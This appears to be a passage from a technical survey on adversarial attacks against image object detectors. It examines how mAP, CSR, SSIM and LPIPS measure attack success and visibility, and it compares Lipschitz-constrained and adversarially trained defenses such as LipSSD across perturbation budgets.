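CAA and EBAD can also count an attack as successful when it doesn't lower mAP. Both require only that the detector return a box with the target label that overlaps the victim with an IoU above 0.3, so the original label doesn't have to disappear. Suppose a perturbation adds a "cat" box on top of each of the four dogs and leaves the "dog" boxes alone. Non-maximum suppression runs separately for each class, so both sets of boxes remain. The attack succeeds on all four dogs, but the AP for dogs is still 1, and mAP is too if the test set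 contains no cats.

The confidence threshold can also hide a successful attack. If an attack lowers the confidence of every box from about 0.9 to about 0.3 without changing their order, AP stays the same, as long as the evaluation includes low-confidence boxes. A system that ignores boxes below 0.5 would detect nothing. Pham and colleagues show an image in which the detector returns no boxes at a threshold of 0.50 but still returns some inaccurate ones at 0.25. They computed their mAP results at 0.50, so those results count objects that fall below that level as missed.

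### Separating location errors from label errors

Winter and colleagues report two more scores alongside mAP. The first, AP_loc, is AP computed after merging all classes into one, so a box only has to be in the right place. The second is the classification success ratio, or CSR. For each true object, it takes the most confident box with an IoU above 0.5 and checks the label:

CSR = (objects for which that box has the right label) / (all true objects)

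For the four dogs, the scores come out like this, assuming that the false boxes don't overlap the dogs:

| Effect of the attack | AP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes vanish | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Twelve false boxes, ranked above | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Twelve false boxes, ranked below | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All labels change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All boxes shift too far | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A more confident "cat" box on every dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |

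AP_loc stays at 1 when only the labels are wrong, and CSR stays at 1 when the only errors are false boxes elsewhere in the image. In the last row, CSR is the only score that the attack changes.

The table shows that CSR depends on localization failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. An object that vanishes has no box with the right label but still counts in the denominator, so a low CSR points to wrong labels only if AP_loc has not also dropped. Dividing by the number of objects that have a well-placed box, whatever its label, would remove this dependence.

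Comparing the two scores can still help identify the kinds of errors an attack causes. EBAD lowered YOLOv3's CSR by 51% but its AP_loc by only 19.5%, as expected if most of the errors were wrong labels. OSFD had the opposite pattern. YOLOv3 still labeled about 26% of all objects correctly, but its AP_loc was only about 5. If the detector had simply missed the other objects, AP_loc should have been around 26 or higher, so much of the damage must have come from false or badly placed boxes that ranked above the correct ones. This fits Ding and colleagues' account of how the attack works.

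### The grey picture again

When an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5 turns every image into the same grey picture, a classifier can still be right on one class. A detector usually does much worse, because it also has to get the location right.

If the detector resizes all images to the same dimensions, every copy of the grey picture becomes the same input and produces the same boxes with the same confidences. Suppose that the output is one "dog" box in the middle, and that the test set has 1,000 images and 100 dogs. If the box happens to match 10 of those dogs, 10 of the detector's 1,000 detections are correct. All have the same confidence, so their ranking is arbitrary and precision is about 0.01 throughout. Recall stops at 0.1, so AP is about 0.001.

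A longer list doesn't help much, because each additional box may match a few more dogs but also adds 1,000 detections, nearly all of them false. AP for a class can't be much higher than the share of images that have an object of that class in the single best spot, and that share is small in ordinary photographs. It would be high in a set of passport photos, where a fixed box labelled "face" could be right nearly every time.

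With a budget of 1, the attacker can turn each test image into any valid image, not only a grey one. If the detector returns no boxes for some valid image, the attacker can turn every test image into that one, and mAP is then exactly 0, however good the detector is on ordinary photographs.

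## What detectors score under stated budgets

Attacks bring the mAP of undefended detectors close to 0 by changing pixel values by a tiny fraction of their range. Most undefended detectors therefore score about the same at the budgets researchers usually pick, and the scores are informative mainly for defended detectors. Even then, the budget alone doesn't determine the score, because a perturbation that makes one copy of a detector fail can barely affect another copy of the same design.

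### Undefended detectors

Lébé and colleagues attacked an ordinary SSD in six ways. Two used projected gradient descent, one on the classification loss and one on the localization loss. The others were DAG and the fabrication, vanishing and mislabelling versions of TOG. All six had an L2 budget and ran for 40 to 100 steps, enough to use the whole budget.

| Test images | L2 budget | Average change per value | mAP@50 without attack | mAP@50 under attack |
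|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 300×300 | 3 | 1.5 grey levels | 78.7 | 0.0 to 2.6 |
| KITTI, 1024×1024 | 1 | 0.14 | 79.8 | 20.9 to 34.8 |
| KITTI, 1024×1024 | 3 | 0.43 | 79.8 | 1.6 to 13.4 (TOG only) |
| LARD, 1024×1024 | 1 | 0.14 | 95.1 | 1.6 to 16.0 |

On Pascal VOC, all six attacks remove almost all of the score, so the choice of attack hardly matters. On KITTI, a budget of 1 leaves SSD with a quarter to almost half of its score, and a budget of 3 removes most of what remained.

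LARD is a set of runway images from flight simulators. Its images are as large as the KITTI ones and the budget is the same, yet SSD loses far more of its score. Most LARD images contain a single, very small runway, which probably gives the detector little evidence to fall back on once a perturbation disturbs part of it. (The LARD row covers four attacks on 1,000 random test images. The two attacks that change labels don't apply, since a runway is the only kind of object.)

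Other detector designs do no better. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked six detectors for driving scenes with 40 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 16 grey levels. The detectors scored between 28.7 and 31.8 mAP without an attack. Under attack, five fell below 0.2 and the sixth fell to 1.5.

OSFD needs less than half that budget. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, it changed pixel values by at most about 7 grey levels and reduced mAP to 6.6 for YOLOv3, 3.4 for Faster R-CNN, and 0.5 for Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object.

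### Random noise of the same strength

A detector that fails after a change of one or two grey levels might be sensitive to any change. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* by applying both attacks and random noise to the same Faster R-CNN. Their detector represents each class with a Hadamard code, a string of ones and zeros with built-in redundancy, and contradictions within the predicted code help flag attacked images. On ordinary Pascal VOC images, it scores about the same as a standard Faster R-CNN, 40.4 against 41.0 on the COCO average.

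A perturbation's strength here is its root-mean-square change per value, and the tested strengths run from 0.25 to 16, which only make sense as grey levels. Up to a strength of 2, neither Gaussian noise nor salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) lowered the score on Pascal VOC. Four TOG attacks lowered it substantially in that range and left it near zero from a strength of 4. From 4 upwards, the noise also lowered the score, but far less. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, the noise had no effect until the strength passed 4.

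The Gaussian noise, if anything, changes the image more than the attacks do. The attacks keep every value within ε of the original, so their root-mean-square change can't exceed ε, while the noise moves about a third of the values by more than ε. The detector fails because of the pattern of the change, which is consistent with the cancellation argument for linear models.

### Sixty-one detectors at one budget

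*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers many more models. Its detection half, DetecBench, compares 61 detectors, most of them on COCO, at an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. It runs 20 steps each of PGD with a random start and the basic iterative method, which is the same search started from the original image. Each detector's result is the lower of its two scores.

Detectors that score well on ordinary images did not reliably score well under attack. The paper describes the link between the two scores as weak in one place and absent in another. A few recent detectors, including DINO, DDQ-DETR, GLIP and RTMDet, did stand out under attack, but only with large backbones. Transformer backbones did marginally better than convolutional ones, and the number of parameters mattered only moderately.

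Under the single-step fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack with the same budget of 8 grey levels, most detectors' scores rose and fell with their clean scores. Unlike the stronger attack's results, these alone would have suggested that detectors become more robust as they improve on ordinary images.

The other half of the paper, on models that label every pixel, shows that a large budget and a short search can make a model look more robust than it is. At 8 grey levels almost all of these models failed completely, and the paper calls such attacks too strong for studying correlations. One model, Mask2Former, seemed slightly more robust than the rest. But when the researchers ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of only 2 grey levels, Mask2Former scored 0.35% and another model, SegFormer, scored 3.8%. They concluded that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack".

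That is also a reason to treat DetecBench's ranking with caution. The effect of its attacks seemed to level off after about 10 steps, but the attacks are general-purpose, and the paper acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to detectors. The results support the claim that high clean scores don't guarantee robustness more strongly than they support the order of the leading models.

### A detector with a limit on its sensitivity

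LipSSD, the detector that Lébé and colleagues built, has a defense in its architecture. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of K in the L2 norm if, for every image and every perturbation,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

K limits how far the output can move per unit of perturbation. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on K. If each of 16 layers can stretch a change by up to a factor of 1.5, the bound is 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. If no layer can stretch a change, the bound is 1, and a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 moves the output by at most 3.

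For a linear or convolutional layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the most by which the layer stretches any direction. Dividing the weights by that value brings the constant down to 1, but it also shrinks every other direction, and after many layers the useful signal fades. LipSSD instead pushes all the singular values towards 1 by repeating the update

M ← 1.5 · M − 0.5 · M Mᵀ M

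where M holds the layer's weights. The update turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

Lébé and colleagues did not apply the limit to the part of the network that computes box positions, and they kept one pooling layer that can triple a change. They offer evidence from attacks but no guarantee that any detection survives. They also built SLipSSD, which multiplies the output of each convolutional layer by a factor that depends on the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. This raises both the Lipschitz constant and the clean score.

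The temperature, τ, adjusts the balance between accuracy and robustness. Training multiplies the class scores by τ before computing the cross-entropy, then divides the loss by τ. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 1. With τ = 1, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.73, so training keeps widening the lead. With τ = 10, the probability is already 0.99995, so widening the lead would barely reduce the loss. A wider lead takes a larger perturbation to overturn. When Lébé and colleagues trained SLipSSD with lower temperatures, it scored lower on clean images but kept more of its score under attack.

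These are the mAP@50 scores on Pascal VOC at an L2 budget of 3:

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| PGD on the classification loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| PGD on the localization loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG, fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

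SSD has the highest score without an attack and the lowest under all six attacks. The choice of attack makes no practical difference for SSD but a large one for LipSSD, which loses 4.6 points under the mislabelling attack and 40 under the attack on the classification loss. Testing only the mislabelling attack would therefore greatly overstate LipSSD's robustness, and its lowest score across the six is the best available estimate. All six are white-box attacks, so the comparison lacks the black-box check that has exposed gradient masking in other defenses.

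### Rankings that change with the budget

On KITTI the same detectors change places as the budget grows. The table gives mAP@50 at L2 budgets of 1 and 3.

| Attack and budget | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Vanishing, 1 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Vanishing, 3 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |
| Mislabelling, 1 | 34.8 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Mislabelling, 3 | 13.4 | 47.8 | 72.8 |
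| Fabrication, 1 | 21.1 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Fabrication, 3 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 46.3 |

Under the vanishing attack, SLipSSD is ahead by 0.4 points at a budget of 1 and behind by 21.7 at a budget of 3. It starts from a higher clean score and falls faster, so its lead lasts only while the budget is small. (Lébé and colleagues write that SLipSSD also leads under the mislabelling attack at a budget of 1, but their own figures put LipSSD ahead by 0.1.)

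The budget at which LipSSD overtakes SLipSSD also depends on the attack. PGD on the classification loss is the strongest attack on both Lipschitz detectors at a budget of 1. LipSSD already leads by 65.3 to 53.8 under that attack, so the two curves cross somewhere below 1. Someone who tested only the vanishing attack at a budget of 1 would conclude that the two detectors are equally robust and recommend SLipSSD for its clean score.

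The gap between defended and undefended detectors is much clearer. Under PGD on the localization loss, LipSSD scored 70.4 at a budget of 1 and 48.9 at a budget of 3, while SSD scored 27.5 and 7.0. The same changes also helped FCOS, a detector that works without default boxes. On KITTI, the constrained version of FCOS scored at least 69.0 under all six attacks at a budget of 1, while the ordinary version fell as low as 35.1. The changes lowered clean scores by 4 points on KITTI and 7.7 on LARD.

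### Adversarial training at a larger budget

Adversarial training changes a model's parameters rather than its architecture. Each training step attacks the current model, then adjusts it to resist that attack. Lébé and colleagues used a version for detectors that Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang published in 2019. They trained with PGD attacks on the classification and localization losses under an L2 budget of 1, and tested with a budget of 5, or about 2.5 grey levels per value on Pascal VOC.

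| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | SSD, adversarially trained | SLipSSD, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| PGD, classification loss (used in training) | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| PGD, localization loss (used in training) | 1.7 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG, fabrication | 0.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG, vanishing | 0.9 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
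| TOG, mislabelling | 0.5 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

SLipSSD on its own looked fairly well defended at a budget of 3. At 5 it loses most of that advantage, and its score drops from 40.0 to 13.6 under the mislabelling attack and from 7.0 to 0.7 under DAG. Adversarial training helps far more at this budget, although it never used a perturbation with an L2 norm above 1.

The case for combining the two defenses is weaker than the largest reported gain suggests. Lébé and colleagues report gains of up to 15 points on attacks not used in training, but that is the gain under the mislabelling attack, and the gain under the vanishing attack is 1.6 points. On the two attacks used in training, the combination does slightly worse than adversarially trained SSD. SSD, the simpler detector, also has the better worst score, 15.1 (under DAG) compared with 13.2 for the combination.

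Details unrelated to the defense can affect scores just as much. To stay close to the original method, Lébé and colleagues also trained an SSD with batch normalization, a standard step that rescales activations during training. It scored 46.6 without an attack, compared with 64.1 for the version without batch normalization, and scored lower under all six attacks.

### Training on attacks from other work

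Winter and colleagues asked which existing attacks make the best training data. They fine-tuned copies of a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on attacked Pascal VOC images, using a different attack or mixture of attacks for each copy. Then they measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on the VOC test set.

Their attacks all have a parameter called ε, but it doesn't always mean a budget. For EBAD it is the L∞ budget of the final perturbation. For CAA it limits each step and not the total, and OSFD with ε = 5 produces changes of up to 7 grey levels. Only the EBAD results can be read as points on a score–budget curve:

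| YOLOv3 fine-tuned on | No attack | EBAD, 10 grey levels | EBAD, 30 | EBAD, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 75.8 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary VOC images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 32.7 | 28.1 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 73.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| EBAD images, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 64.8 |

Increasing the budget fivefold lowers the original detector's score by only 3.9 points, because most of the drop has already occurred at 10 grey levels. The score levels off at around 18 because EBAD targets one object per image and may not affect the others. OSFD reduces the same detector's score to 6.6 with a much smaller perturbation.

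The same increase in the budget lowers the score of the detector trained on OSFD images by 20.1 points. At a budget of 10, this detector scores 3.6 points higher than the one trained on EBAD images, but at a budget of 50 it scores 12.5 points lower. As on KITTI, which of the two detectors scores higher depends on the budget.

The mixture nearly matched the better of the two at both ends. Under OSFD it scored 68.9, compared with 69.1 for the detector trained on OSFD alone and 49.4 for the one trained on EBAD alone. Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks which cause different kinds of error complement each other. Adding ordinary images to a training set made entirely of CAA images, so that only a quarter came from CAA, lowered the detector's score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0 and raised its score without an attack by only about 2 points.

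### Were the attacks recomputed?

A white-box test of a defended detector requires perturbations computed for that detector. Winter and colleagues write that they tested the fine-tuned detectors "against the same set of attacks" as the undefended ones. They don't mention recomputing the perturbations, and the scores suggest that they reused the old ones.

The clearest sign is that some detectors score higher under attack than without one. The detector trained on EBAD images scores 68.7 on clean images, 70.0 under EBAD at 10 grey levels, and 69.4 under the weaker version of CAA. A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so an attack with full access to a detector shouldn't raise its score, but a perturbation made for different parameters easily can, especially if the detector was trained on images with similar patterns.

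Fine-tuning on ordinary images supports the same conclusion. It includes no defense, yet it raised the score under EBAD at 10 grey levels from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a better match between training and test images, since the original YOLOv3 had been trained only on COCO. That may be part of the reason, but fine-tuning also changes the parameters that the attack had used, and this alone could make a perturbation computed before fine-tuning less effective.

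If the perturbations were generated against the original YOLOv3, the table measures how well each detector resists an attacker who has only that model. This is realistic because many deployed detectors start from public parameters. But the table doesn't measure white-box robustness, and an adaptive attack on the OSFD-trained detector could reduce its score far below 73.6. The fall to 53.5 at 50 grey levels still shows that a larger budget can reveal differences that don't appear at a smaller one.

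### One attack, two copies of YOLOv3

Perturbations can fail to transfer even between two implementations of the same detector. Winter and colleagues computed TOG perturbations for the YOLOv3 that came with TOG's code, then gave the perturbed images to the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used object-detection library.

| TOG attack | mAP of TOG's YOLOv3 | mAP of MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
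| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack lowers one copy's score by 77 points and the other's by 16. Both copies received the same images and perturbations, so the budget can't explain the difference. Their different parameters and surrounding code are enough to explain it.

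In the middle column, the fabrication, vanishing and mislabelling attacks leave scores between 16 and 37, but Chow and colleagues had reported scores below 5 for the same attacks on YOLOv3. The clean scores also differ (83 in the original paper and 78.72 here), so the two tests can't have been identical. Until someone explains the differences, neither set of numbers is a reliable guide to TOG's effect at its usual budget.

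### Resizing an attacked image

Resizing an attacked image can remove much of the perturbation's effect. Detectors usually resize an image before processing it, and AFOG, which Yahn designed to attack transformer-based detectors, computes its perturbation at the new size. In a test by Winter and colleagues, AFOG with an L∞ budget of 30 grey levels cut DETR's mAP on Pascal VOC from 80.3 to 13.23. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, the mAP rose to 66.56, recovering about four-fifths of the loss.

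Resizing blends neighboring pixels, which probably explains most of the recovery. If an attack raises one pixel by 30 grey levels and lowers the next by 30, their average doesn't change. Resizing therefore removes patterns that depend on such fine alternation, but not smoother ones.

None of this makes DETR robust. An attacker who knows about the resizing can include it in the gradient computation, as adaptive attacks do with other image transformations. OSFD already includes random resizing in its search, and its perturbations, computed for other detectors, lowered DETR's mAP by about 90% in the same benchmark. Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their main comparison because they were interested in attacks that transfer. The relevant figure for a white-box test of DETR is 13.23.

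### Backbones and transfer

Chen and colleagues studied transfer more systematically, testing each model on the perturbations made for every other model. The table shows results for four of their detectors at a budget of 16 grey levels. ResNet-50 is a convolutional backbone, and Swin-T and PVT are transformers.

| Detector under test | No attack | Attack on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Attack on Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Attack on RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Attack on RetinaNet, PVT |
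|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 18.4 | 0.34 | 11.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 0.01 | 10.2 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 0.04 |

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone drops to 0.34 under an attack made against RetinaNet, a different kind of detector with the same backbone. It scores 18.4 under an attack made against another Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone. Sharing a backbone matters much more for an attack's transfer than sharing the rest of the design, which supports OSFD's focus on the backbone.

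The same detector can score 0.18, 0.34, 11.8 or 18.4 under the same budget and attack method, depending only on which model supplied the gradients. A black-box result is nearly impossible to interpret without the name of the surrogate model.

### DINO under transferred and direct attacks

Winter and colleagues' strongest claim about transfer is that every attack they tested fails to transfer to DINO, a recent transformer-based detector. DINO's mAP on Pascal VOC is 89.6 without an attack. CAA and EBAD, computed on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, lowered it by less than 5%. Winter and colleagues write that the drop under OSFD was also limited, at 27.3%.

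Their table doesn't quite support that, because the 27.3% figure is for OSFD computed on YOLOv3, and the version computed on Mask R-CNN lowered DINO's mAP by 40.2%, to about 54. That Mask R-CNN and DINO both have Swin backbones, so the larger drop is what the results of Chen and colleagues would suggest. Part of DINO's apparent resistance may be due to most of the surrogates being convolutional.

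(The breakdown into localization and classification errors in the same paper also needs care. It lists identical numbers for FCOS and Mask R-CNN in every column, although their mAP results differ. The numbers probably belong to FCOS. For every other detector, the localization score without an attack is higher than the mAP, but Mask R-CNN would have a localization score of 81.6 and an mAP of 86.9.)

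DINO resists perturbations made for most other detectors but fails under attacks computed on DINO itself. Yahn ran AFOG on twelve transformer-based detectors, using COCO images and 10 steps. DINO with a large Swin backbone, the same combination that Winter and colleagues tested, fell from 56.8 mAP to 7.3, a loss of 87%. The vanishing version of AFOG reduced it to 2.4, a loss of 96%. The clean score of 56.8 is lower than 89.6 because the dataset and the scoring differ.

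Yahn's results also show that a direct test with only one attack can be misleading. The general version of AFOG reduced AlignDETR, another of the twelve detectors, from 51.4 mAP to 18.1, which made it look more robust than DINO, but the fabrication version reduced it to 1.4.

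## Whether a budget keeps a perturbation invisible

A budget limits a perturbation's norm, which doesn't directly measure what researchers usually set the budget to achieve. They may want the change to go unnoticed, the picture to keep its meaning so that the original labels and boxes still apply, or the limit to describe what a real attacker could do. A limit that suits one of these aims can be useless for another.

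### What a norm misses

Here are three more changes to a 300×300 color image, on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Change | L2 | L∞ | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 10 grey levels | 20 | 0.04 | A slightly brighter picture |
| A 12×12 square goes from black to white | 21 | 1 | An obvious white spot |
| A picture of one vertical black-and-white edge shifts sideways by a pixel | 30 | 1 | Almost nothing |

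The shift has the largest L2 norm and is probably the hardest to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use a one-pixel shift to show that a subtle change can be large under every norm. They also reprint a set of images that are all the same L2 distance from one photograph, though some look much more like it than others. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for one.

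Norms are no better at tracking meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm left the goldfinch perfectly recognizable. (They call the noise imperceptible, which seems generous. At the usual ImageNet sizes it would be 9 to 12 grey levels per value.)

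They point out that this will happen in any dataset with small objects, which includes most detection datasets. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.8 can erase an 8×8-pixel object that differs from its background by 51 grey levels in every colour channel. That is within the budget of 3 that Lébé and colleagues used. Few objects in a 300×300 photograph are that small, but a distant car in a 1024×1024 road scene could be.

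A norm is even less useful for describing what an attacker can do. Changing every pixel by one grey level requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. Someone standing at an intersection doesn't have that access, but can put a bag over the stop sign with almost no effort, and this changes the image enormously in any norm.

### How SSIM and LPIPS compare images

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images through small windows at the same position in each. For one window the formula is

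SSIM = (2·μ_x·μ_y + c₁)(2·σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance and σ_xy is the covariance of the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0 to 1 scale, prevent division by zero. The left-hand factors compare brightness, and the right-hand factors compare contrast and pattern. The image's score is the average over all windows, and it is 1 if the two images are identical.

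An attack can raise half the pixels in a window by 8 grey levels and lower the other half by 8, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. This lowers SSIM to 0.48 in a perfectly flat window, such as clear sky, but only to 0.99 in a busy window where brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, although the L∞ norm is the same in both. Brightening a mid-grey window evenly by 10 grey levels has a larger L∞ norm, yet SSIM stays at 0.997.

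SSIM still depends on exact position. If a shirt has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by a pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The covariance turns negative and SSIM drops to almost −1, though a person would see the same shirt.

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what a neural network extracts from the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it after finding that the internal features of image classifiers match human judgments of similarity surprisingly well. It is a distance, so identical images score 0. The calculation runs as follows:

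1. Feed both images through a classifier such as AlexNet or VGG.
2. At several layers, record the activations. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a map of where one feature occurs in the image.
3. Normalize the activations, so that overall strength doesn't dominate.
4. For each channel, take the squared difference between the two maps and average it over all positions.
5. Multiply each average by a weight for that channel and add everything up.

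*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes this as

LPIPS(X, Y) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij · MSE(X_ij, Y_ij)

where X_ij and Y_ij are the normalized maps for channel j of layer i, and MSE is the mean squared difference. If there were only two channels, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and mean squared differences of 0.2 and 0.4, the distance would be 0.14.

Zhang and colleagues derived the weights from human judgments. They showed people a 64×64 patch with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original, collecting about 484,000 judgments at roughly three seconds each. In a separate check, people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Features from trained deep networks matched the human answers much better than SSIM did, even without the weights, but features from an untrained network did far worse.

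The human judgments behind LPIPS included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks, but not the adversarial perturbations that attack papers use it to score. The score also depends on the network used to compute it. Winter and colleagues used AlexNet, while *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on recognizing generated images, mainly used VGG16, so a threshold from one doesn't carry over to the other.

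### How visible the attacks on detectors are

Winter and colleagues measured the perturbations in their benchmark in four ways. The table gives averages over the Pascal VOC 2007 test images, with both norms on the 0 to 255 scale. OSFD appears twice because they computed it on two detectors.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
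| OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD, from YOLOv3 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

L∞ is almost useless for ranking the attacks by LPIPS. PhantomSponges has the highest L∞ but only the fourth-highest LPIPS. L2 is much better, with one pair out of order, so Winter and colleagues suggest it as a more sensible constraint. SSIM and LPIPS rank all eight rows identically, so these averages give no reason to prefer one over the other.

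Their main example is OSFD, which has the lowest L∞ in the benchmark. But they quote its LPIPS as 0.19, while EBAD's is 0.11 at ε = 10. They conclude that L∞ completely fails to model what people see.

That example is weaker evidence than it appears, because OSFD resizes images, and Winter and colleagues measured L∞ at the attack's own resolution but the other three metrics after resizing back. A VOC photograph is at most 500 pixels on a side, so it has at most 750,000 values. If none of them changed by more than 7, the L2 norm couldn't exceed 6,062, but OSFD's average L2 norms are 7,708 and 8,256. The resizing must also have altered the images, probably by blurring fine detail, and this may account for some of the LPIPS score. Resizing a clean image there and back and measuring its LPIPS would show how much of the score comes from resizing.

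The CAA results support the same point about L∞ without this problem. At ε = 10, CAA's L∞ is more than four times EBAD's, but its LPIPS is only 0.02 higher. Large changes to a few pixel values barely affect how the picture looks.

Winter and colleagues found perturbations hard to see when the average LPIPS was below 0.2, and saw artifacts when it was above 0.3. They describe these thresholds as a purely empirical observation and ran no study with human viewers. EBAD at ε = 50 had an LPIPS of 0.62 and badly distorted the images.

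Scores also vary widely around the average, so the same attack with the same settings can be invisible on one photograph and obvious on another. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one in five CAA images falls below 0.2, and about one in ten OSFD images computed on YOLOv3 exceeds 0.3.

### One symbol, several limits

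Part of the confusion comes from ε itself, which isn't always a budget for the finished perturbation. The table puts each attack's setting next to the measured result:

| Attack | What ε limits | Setting | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | L∞ of the finished perturbation | 10 | L∞ of 10.0 |
| CAA | L∞ of each step | 10 | L∞ of 43.5 |
| OSFD | L∞, but the result exceeds it | 5 | L∞ of 7.0 |
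| PhantomSponges | L2 | 70 | L2 of 38 on the 0 to 1 scale |

With a step limit of 10 grey levels, an attack can raise a value by 10 four times and end up 40 away from the original without breaking the limit. The bug in the first re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere had the same effect. Tripling CAA's ε from 10 to 30 raised the average L∞ by only 29%, so the average L∞ isn't proportional to ε.

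Comparing how much EBAD and CAA lower mAP at the same ε can therefore favor either attack, because one may change the image more than the other. At ε = 10, CAA changes the image more in both L2 and L∞. At ε = 30, CAA still has the larger L∞, but EBAD has the larger L2, and EBAD's changes are more visible as measured by both SSIM and LPIPS.

### Does an attack have to be invisible?

Gilmer and colleagues asked a more basic question, which is why an attacker would care. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original. In 2018 they couldn't find a convincing one. They did find plenty of attackers with looser limits:

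| What the attacker has to respect | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | None found |
| The content of a given original survives | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input looks genuine | A disguise that has to get past a security guard |
| The input carries some content | Spam |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

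Attackers can use a visible change when they can't manage an invisible one. The viewers of the boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a thick border. Spammers build their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare with. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can hide the license plate behind fake mud. Subtlety still helps attackers, because an attack that nobody notices lasts longer and is easier to deny.

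Attackers may not need a perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues describe what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. A defense that lowers the clean score makes this attack easier. LipSSD has a lower clean score than ordinary SSD, so by that standard it would be less secure against an attacker who can choose the image.

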